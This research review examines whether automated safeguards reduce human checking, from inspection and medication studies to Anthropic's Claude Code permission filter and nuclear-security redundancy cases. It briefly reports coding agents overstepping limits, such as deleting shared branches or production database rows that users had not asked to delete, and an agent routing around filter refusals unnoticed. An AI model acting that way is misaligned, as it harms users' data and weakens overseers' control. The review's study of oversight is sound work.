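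In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. In the other, second inspectors saw marks they thought came from their partner. These marks were scripted, and all were correct until the last quarter, when they stopped appearing. The table gives the share of targets people found. For the second experiment, it covers only the last quarter.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
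|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's marks hidden | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Partner's marks shown | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

When the marks were hidden, neither partner slackened. The pairs found almost exactly what the product formula predicts from their members' individual catch rates (73%), so the partners' misses were close to independent. When the marks were shown, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors 7.0, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. Second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone and found about as many targets. Much of the gap between the partners arose because first inspectors, who knew someone would see their marks, took longer than people working alone, although that difference just missed significance.

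In both experiments, pairs found far more than individuals. But the pairs were formed only in the analysis, and no participant saw a partner's marks. This may overstate the benefit of pairing in the second experiment, because a real second inspector could have relied on the first inspector's marks in the last quarter too.

Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found larger losses. In one, a second person checked a document less thoroughly and missed more errors only when the first checker had been highly reliable. The chemical-plant inspectors also made less effort only when they saw a reliable partner's results, and pairs still caught more defects than individuals. Redundancy failed most clearly when people monitored the same automatic system at the same time. In two aviation studies, for example, two-person crews caught no more autopilot failures than one person did.

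An engineer who sees a filter's verdict before she reads a command is like the second inspectors who could see the marks. If she judges the command first, she is more like those who couldn't.

### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have had a second nurse confirm the patient, the medicine and the dose before certain drugs are given. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which wards made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that this 29% reduction was large enough to matter clinically.

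A 29% reduction could mean that the second nurse stops only 29% of the errors that reach her, or that she stops 60% but the first nurse has become less careful, so that 5.3 errors per 1,000 reach her instead of 2.98. The final error rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require counting the errors that remain after the first check and before the second.

Researchers have seldom recorded whether the second check took place as intended. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a systematic review found too little evidence to say that double-checking lowers error rates, partly because most comparisons did not define independent checking or examine whether nurses did it. The intensive-care study itself found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff had double-checked the prescription.

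*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, explains that a signature on the form can mean that a nurse worked out the dose afresh or just confirmed a figure that a colleague read aloud. The reasons nurses give for skipping the check include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk is low. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item.

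These failures may have nothing to do with social loafing. A nurse who can't find a colleague to do the second check hasn't become less careful because someone else is checking her work. But the patient still gets less protection than the hospital's policy assumes, and a manager who counted on two independent checks would overestimate safety whether the cause was social loafing or an unavailable colleague.

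Comparisons between hospitals are hard to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, found that units which double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. A partial check is unlikely to be worse than none, so it is more plausible that some units introduced checks for their most dangerous drugs after suffering errors, or that units which check selectively also report more of their errors.

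### Recruiters with better and worse advice

If people check less when the other checker is good, better AI could produce worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive either no AI advice or advice at one of three quality levels, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

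| Advice | Accuracy of the advice alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Near-perfect predictions | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. People often cite the experiment as proof that good AI makes people careless, but it provides better evidence that weak advice increases effort, relative to no advice, than that strong advice reduces it.

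The evidence that recruiters' accuracy differed between the weaker and stronger AI is also weak. The difference is one percentage point when decisions are scored simply as right or wrong, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.52). It reaches borderline significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate, and points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. Recruiters read that one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some".

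Collins also draws attention to recruiters overruling good advice. The stronger AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to 74%. Even recruiters with near-perfect advice got about 15% of decisions wrong. The equivalent for the coding team would be refusing many harmless commands, in which case a planned replacement would do better than human review. A replacement does better only when the AI is better than the people at the whole task. The students inspecting after the robot could add something even when they were less accurate than it was, because they only had to find what it had missed.

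Dell'Acqua's study dates from 2022, and its AI consisted of prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a more recent article he co-wrote, still lists the study as a working paper.

### When no warning looks like approval

A checker may also relax because a safeguard has left an item unmarked. If a robot puts red marks around faults on circuit boards, the checker may infer that an unmarked board has none. This inference is different from inattention, and it is partly right, since a good safeguard makes the items it passes safer on average. It becomes a mistake when the checker trusts those items more than the safeguard's catch rate justifies, or treats the missing mark as evidence about dangers the safeguard doesn't check for.

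The best-known evidence comes from *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), in which Pennycook and colleagues asked Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. Without warnings, participants would have shared about 30% of the false headlines. When some false headlines were stamped "false", participants would have shared 16% of those but 36% of the unstamped false ones. Stamping some true headlines "true" as well removed this increase, presumably because participants no longer took a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true.

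At those rates, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about a third of them. This assumes that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same however few carry a warning, which is doubtful because readers who rarely see warnings have less reason to notice when one is missing. However, in a similar experiment published the same year, Clayton and colleagues found that tagging some false headlines did not change how much people believed the untagged ones.

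More recent experiments have tested labels that identify content as AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Wittenberg and colleagues likewise found that labels on AI-made posts lowered belief in them whether or not the posts were misleading. These findings concern labelled items, but they suggest that readers take a label about an item's origin as a judgement of its accuracy, so some readers may also assume that unlabelled posts are accurate.

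An engineer whose filter flags only dangerous commands is similarly tempted to treat a command with no flag as approved. Adding the notice "not checked for whether this is what you asked for" to the display would work like the stamps on true headlines, because she would have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing flag.

### Losing the skill to check

In the experiments so far, people could presumably have gone back to checking carefully as soon as they saw a reason to. If people have lost the skill of checking, though, removing the safeguard won't restore the old catch rate, at least not quickly. A company that found its filter unreliable might be unable to rely on its engineers' checks instead.

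The evidence that has attracted most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. AI assistance marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such a system. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for other factors.

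The review calls this an early signal. The doctors were not randomly assigned, so differences between the patients, the seasons or general trends could explain part of the fall, and three months on either side is a short time. A lower detection rate also doesn't prove a loss of skill, because a doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the system is off, yet still be able to search. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on.

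Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

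AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before the AI was introduced. Of the six experienced doctors, three found less than before and three found more.

The results of the two studies are partly compatible. In the Polish study, exposure to AI was associated with a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma (interval 11% to 47%). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the reduction was 7%, with an interval from a 24% reduction to a 12% increase. A reduction of between 11% and 24% would fit both, though the outcomes are not identical. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients in the same months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the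 doctors had probably changed their habits rather than lost skill, and the danger would be greatest where a safeguard is available only some of the time.

Another possible reason the experienced Norwegians lost nothing is that they never relied on the AI. It hadn't improved their detection, and some doctors dislike its alerts. If so, their result is weak evidence about people who do depend on a safeguard. The less experienced group did benefit from the AI, but three of its seven members did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

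Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, in which adenoma detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas even improved faster. However, doctors tend to improve over three years of practice anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

The assistance can still help while it is switched on. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that randomised trials and meta-analyses consistently show higher adenoma detection with AI, especially for very small growths. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of a type of growth that is usually harmless. Studies of routine practice have been less favourable, and several found no benefit for experienced doctors.

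### Breast screening with AI

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Cymek, some studies of this practice found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, others found no difference, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In one comparison, second readers who couldn't see the first reader's verdict found marginally more cancers than those who could, but also raised slightly more false alarms.

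Early experiments with AI advice gave reason for concern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% and 20% correctly. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be in a useful product, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless many of them were deferring to the advice.

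Large trials in real screening programmes have since had better results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read those with the highest risk, with the AI's marks to help them. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and involved 44% fewer readings.

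Finding more cancers doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, since the extra cases could be tumours that would never have caused harm. The results published in 2026 therefore matter more, because they cover *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those the first screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, which met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not worse.

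MASAI tested a planned replacement and measured the cancers that the whole system missed. Radiologists may well have looked less closely at images with a low score, and the trial can't rule that out. But the result already included the effect of any such lapse, so the people running the programme did not need to assume that the remaining reader would be as careful as before.

PRAIM, a German study of about 460,000 women, added a check after the radiologist's own reading. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. These figures are weaker evidence than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned, but the alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses in women whose mammograms a radiologist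 had first judged normal.

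## How people supervise AI coding agents when automatic checks are available

In each turn, a coding agent takes a user's request, then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, gets stuck or has a question. Under manual approval, Claude Code pauses before it runs a command or changes a file and shows the user what it is about to do. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind. She can also write an *allow-rule*, a line in her settings that approves a class of commands in advance, or start the agent in a bypass mode that has no prompts.

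If a Claude Code user turns on Anthropic's filter, it answers most permission requests for her, and the commands it approves run without a prompt. When it refuses a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the same thing or asks her for permission. The prompts return after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. The engineers in the earlier example kept reviewing every command after the filter was introduced, but this user no longer sees most commands. She can still supervise the agent by agreeing a plan beforehand, watching it work, or reading the finished code.

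### What users did with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at 93%. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. Most commands are harmless, and if 1 in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.

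Users reject plans much more often. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read some of what it shows them. However, they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention very well either.

The settings are better evidence because they show people giving up the chance to check. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had tried bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. The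 62% includes anyone who had ever done either, so it doesn't show how many commands went unread.

People who used bypass mode had stopped checking because the prompts interrupted them, not because they relied on a new safeguard, which that mode lacks. Comparing users' habits before and after they got the filter could therefore make it look responsible for a decline in checking that had already begun. For some users, the filter adds a check where they had none. The company Gusto adopted it because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

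The prompts can also fail when users pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents' mishaps with users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Because the reports cover only mishaps, they can't show how often either kind of approval fails.

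### Testers and the filter on the same commands

The study of 1,053 paid testers discussed earlier measured how well people read such prompts. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

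The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the filter stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline compares different testers rather than the same people before and after they tired. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the decline. The testers had no filter, so their low catch rate can't be a response to one.

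By the counts given earlier, dropping the human review raises the number of missed commands from 110 (10.4%) to 116 (11.0%), about one more in every 175 dangerous commands. People working alone missed 910, so adding the filter and keeping the review should prevent 800 misses. Dropping the review loses six of those 800, an offset share of 0.75%.

The downside is larger for someone who reads better than the average tester. The table shows how many of 100 dangerous commands would get through, given the filter's 89% catch rate. The last two rows are hypothetical and assume that the user and the filter miss commands independently.

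| User's earlier practice | Commands she catches | Get through before the filter | Get through with the filter alone | Get through with the filter and the same review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses the prompts | 0% | 100 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Reads like the average tester | 13.6% | 86.4 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| Reads fairly carefully | 60% | 40 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Reads very carefully | 95% | 5 | 11.0 | 0.6 |

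A user who catches 60% still gains by switching to the filter alone, but she gains about 19% less than if she also kept reviewing. A user who catches more than the filter does is worse off after the switch unless she notices the change and keeps reviewing.

The study doesn't show whether adding the filter makes people read less, because it compares two checks that worked separately, and no tester knew that a filter was also checking the commands. The figure of 110 assumes that people would have caught the same commands with a filter in place. But the study does show how large the loss could be, at most, for people like these testers. If they had stopped reading altogether when the filter was added, only six more commands would have got through.

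It is less certain that this ceiling applies to working developers. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, so real users might do worse. Anthropic commissioned the study to evaluate its own product, and a replication by outsiders on developers' own projects would be more convincing.

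In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, Anthropic found that the filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so indiscriminate blocking doesn't explain the high catch rate.

Some outside evidence suggests that people approve actions they shouldn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approving each action by hand, having an AI model review each one, and writing a policy in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted than either kind of action-by-action review did. Most of these actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

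### Real sessions and heavier use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter.

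Unlike the tester study, this comparison includes people who knew the filter was on, so it reflects any resulting loss of care. It also has more possible sources of error. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. If a refusal by the filter made the system more likely to flag a session, the filter group would contain more sessions in which nothing bad had happened, and its rate would be misleadingly low. Some users in the manual group presumably also had broad allow-rules, in which case many of their commands ran without anyone reading them.

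A rate per session also leaves out exposure. People who use the filter complete about 25% more pull requests (as described in the first section). If they also run 25% more commands of every kind, including dangerous ones, the filter alone would miss 145 dangerous commands instead of 116, still far below the 910 that the testers missed. The number of commands would have to increase nearly eightfold before the filter missed as many dangerous commands as someone who had been reviewing them like the average tester. For a user who had been catching 60% of dangerous commands, it would have to increase about 3.6-fold.

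The count of pull requests may understate how much exposure has grown, because it doesn't measure how many commands the agent ran for each one or what it had access to. According to Anthropic, the company Nuro now runs research agents overnight with the filter on, and its staff review the finished code in the morning. Nobody would approve prompts one by one overnight, so this work requires either the filter or no check while the agent runs.

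Developers also expect to give agents more freedom as safeguards improve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers what would make them willing to grant agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for firm limits on agents, work that is easier to observe, or actions that people can reverse. These developers are predicting their own risk compensation, although giving a well-contained agent more to do may be sensible.

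On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the filter would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Anthropic says its Claude Code tests helped it strengthen the filter across all its products, but the results it published are specific to Claude Code. People who use the other apps may be less able than a programmer to judge a proposed action, so losing their review would matter less. The filter may also catch a different share of harmful actions when the work isn't programming. Without knowing what share these users and the filter each catch, one can't say how much the users gain or lose from the switch.

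### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the company made the filter the default, examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. It reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%.

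Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight strategy. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rival view is that users oversee the agent less, and that interruptions have increased for some other reason.

A rough count supports the company's interpretation, at least for the *number* of interventions. The share of sessions without prompts rises by about 20 percentage points, so roughly 20 in every 100 turns lose their prompts. If each of those 20 turns would have had *n* prompts, and users reject 3% of prompts, there are 0.6*n* fewer rejections and four more interruptions. The total falls only if *n* is about seven or more. The agent takes about ten actions per turn on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026),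 but many of these only read files and need no approval. The total may therefore have held steady or risen.

The kind of intervention has changed, though. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous command among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous.

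Interrupting is also a poor way to stop a single bad command. A user who is watching can halt an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but deleting a database may take a second. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen that long. However, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public API are irreversible. Dropping approval therefore matters mainly for the few actions that can't be undone, where an interruption would probably come too late.

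The rise in interruptions could have several other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product starts newcomers on manual approval by default. The study also included only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more permissive from the start.

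The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. That could mean neglect, or that the agent was doing well. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer mistakes would reduce interventions even if people watched just as closely.

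Data from the developer interface fits the view that oversight has shrunk. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

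The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But the agent has to notice that something is unclear before it asks, so if it mistakes a production database for a test copy, it has no reason to stop.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to read the transcripts and judge who made the decisions. By its estimate, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Experts therefore delegate more of the work, but they may also give better instructions, which would prevent some mistakes before the agent starts.

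Good planning can't replace approving commands, because a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Users may well be supervising the direction of the work as closely as before, but they are checking fewer individual commands.

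Reading the finished code doesn't fill this gap either, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did this more often. So did those aware of security or privacy incidents, perhaps because heavy users of agents hear about more of them. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent the profession.

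People also seem to review an agent's code less closely than a colleague's. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and co-authors, who found that code changes written with AI were merged faster and drew fewer comments and reviews than changes written by people alone. The changes written with AI may have been simpler, which would justify some of the difference.

### Why developers check less

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. This counts against the idea that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. However, these developers mostly gave their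 agents small, quick tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

How closely developers reviewed an agent's work depended on the project. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many took shortcuts, such as judging the work by the agent's plan or skimming its summary of the changes. They also tended to trust the agent more on subjects they knew less about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

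Some developers treated passing tests, which are much quicker to check than the code itself, as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That would be a planned replacement for code review, defensible if the tests covered everything that mattered. Skipping review because the tests happened to pass is closer to behavioural substitution. It is especially risky when the agent also wrote the tests, since the same misunderstanding of the task could affect both the code and the tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because there is too much code to review in full.

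Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, heard similar reasons from 12 regular users of generative AI. The participants checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, and after the AI had repeatedly done well. Some did this knowingly, while others realised only later, as when one found that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. A "don't ask again" button treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, which they advise designers against because the user may just be tired.

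Dissanayake and colleagues then tested how well people judge code that has passed automatic checks. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

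Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that after running the test cases and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried some further check beyond waiting for the automatic one to pass, but in 23 cases it was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. They would have looked diligent in a log, like the students who uncovered most of each circuit board and still missed faults. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

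The experiment had no group without automatic checks, so it can't show that passing checks made people read less. It suggests that a visible failure makes them look more carefully for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference is weak evidence at best.

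If this holds up, a filter could make users more careful when they see it block something. The filter refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto. But because the agent usually finds another way, a user who isn't watching may never notice the refusal and could take a seemingly uneventful session as proof that the agent needs little supervision.

Telling people what they missed may help them more than experiencing occasional failures does. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although practice may account for some of the gain. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but they were better at recognising the defect when their checks exposed it.

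## How AI developers and regulators rely on safeguards: case reports

An organisation can check less even if none of its staff become careless. A manager who believes that a filter deals with dangerous commands may move reviewers to other work or never hire them, and two departments may each assume that the other is doing the checking. Almost nobody has run experiments on such decisions, so most of the evidence comes from reports of individual failures. Banking is an exception, because banks publish annual financial accounts and governments have introduced the relevant safeguard at different times.

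### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts advised the US Congress to station more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act (social loafing). Managers who feel better protected may take on more dangerous work. Sagan calls this overcompensation, and it amounts to risk compensation by an organisation. A single fault may also defeat every layer of protection at once (a common-mode error).

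*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains common-mode errors with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if the other one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1%. A second engine cuts it to 0.03%, a third makes almost no difference, and a fourth raises it to 0.04%. Similarly, each new guard is one more person who might help an attacker.

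Sagan's best-known case, retold in Bunn and Sagan (2014), *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, is the 1984 assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. She had received death threats after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence. The officer in charge later said they had been trying to stop an attack from outside. Two of her own guards killed her, one a long-standing bodyguard and the other newly added. The case shows that reinforcements can include an attacker, but she might not have survived with fewer guards either, because the long-standing bodyguard already had access to her and might have acted alone.

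Other researchers have questioned how far Sagan's argument goes. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and that Apostolakis doubted whether guards are like spare engines, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. For example, if it takes five guards to hold a gate, none of them is a spare. Matthew Bunn, later Sagan's co-author, added that each guard could become more or less effective as the force grows.

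Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a simulation of a security service that hires guards until its managers feel safe. When some guards could be infiltrators and the service's capacity to supervise them stayed fixed, security improved at first and then fell. Shirking alone caused no lasting fall, although Ghaffarzadegan assumed that it has a large effect. In a force 20% larger than necessary, each guard is 30% less effective, so if 10 guards are needed, 12 do the work of 8.4. The force has to grow to about 17 before it matches 10 guards who don't shirk. The simulated managers keep hiring until it does, but a real organisation that stopped at 12 would be less secure than it was with 10.

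Overcompensation alone also left security close to its target, because the managers cut back risky work whenever security fell. All these results depend on curves that Ghaffarzadegan chose without data on real guards. In CISAC's 2017 panel discussion at Stanford, *Insider Threats*, Sagan described his original exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical and said they had realised that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

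### Checks that lapsed and checks nobody was doing

Bunn and Sagan's guide was partly an attempt to fill that gap, and several of its cases concern how one check affects another. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, people in the hallway to a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays, work in the next building set off the American monitor, so staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. This was a planned replacement, but apparently nobody asked whether the Russian monitor was good enough. Having a second monitor probably made it easier to turn off the first. Bunn and Sagan attribute the practice to a poor security culture, and both explanations could be right.

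At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a new intrusion detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The guards apparently grew tired of investigating, and in 2012 three protesters reached the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium before anyone checked the alarms. This counts as behavioural substitution, though the guards had stopped believing the system rather than come to trust it too much. The new system was not the only cause, because the cameras that would have shown the guards what set off an alarm had also been broken for months.

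In a third case, there may have been no check to reduce. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, a counterterrorism task force in San Diego discovered that he was emailing a suspected terrorist. The task force in Washington had jurisdiction. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later messages, and neither was. This would be substitution if San Diego had been reading the messages and stopped because it thought Washington had taken over. But if neither office ever started, the problem was that no one had the job of monitoring them. Reminding staff to stay vigilant might help with a lapse, but it can't fix a lack of assigned responsibility.

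These cases can't show how often one check displaces another, because Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, and nobody writes up the sites where a second monitor caught what the first one missed. Figures drawn only from failures can also mislead. In a study the guide cites of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had previously come to the attention of supervisors or colleagues for worrying behaviour. Ordinary supervision may still have had little chance of identifying them, because other employees behave in worrying ways too. If 1 employee in 10,000 is a saboteur and 5% of the rest also behave in worrying ways, only about 1 in 500 of the employees who attract attention is a saboteur, so a manager who did little about most of these employees wasn't necessarily negligent.

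### Deposit insurance and the depositors who stopped watching

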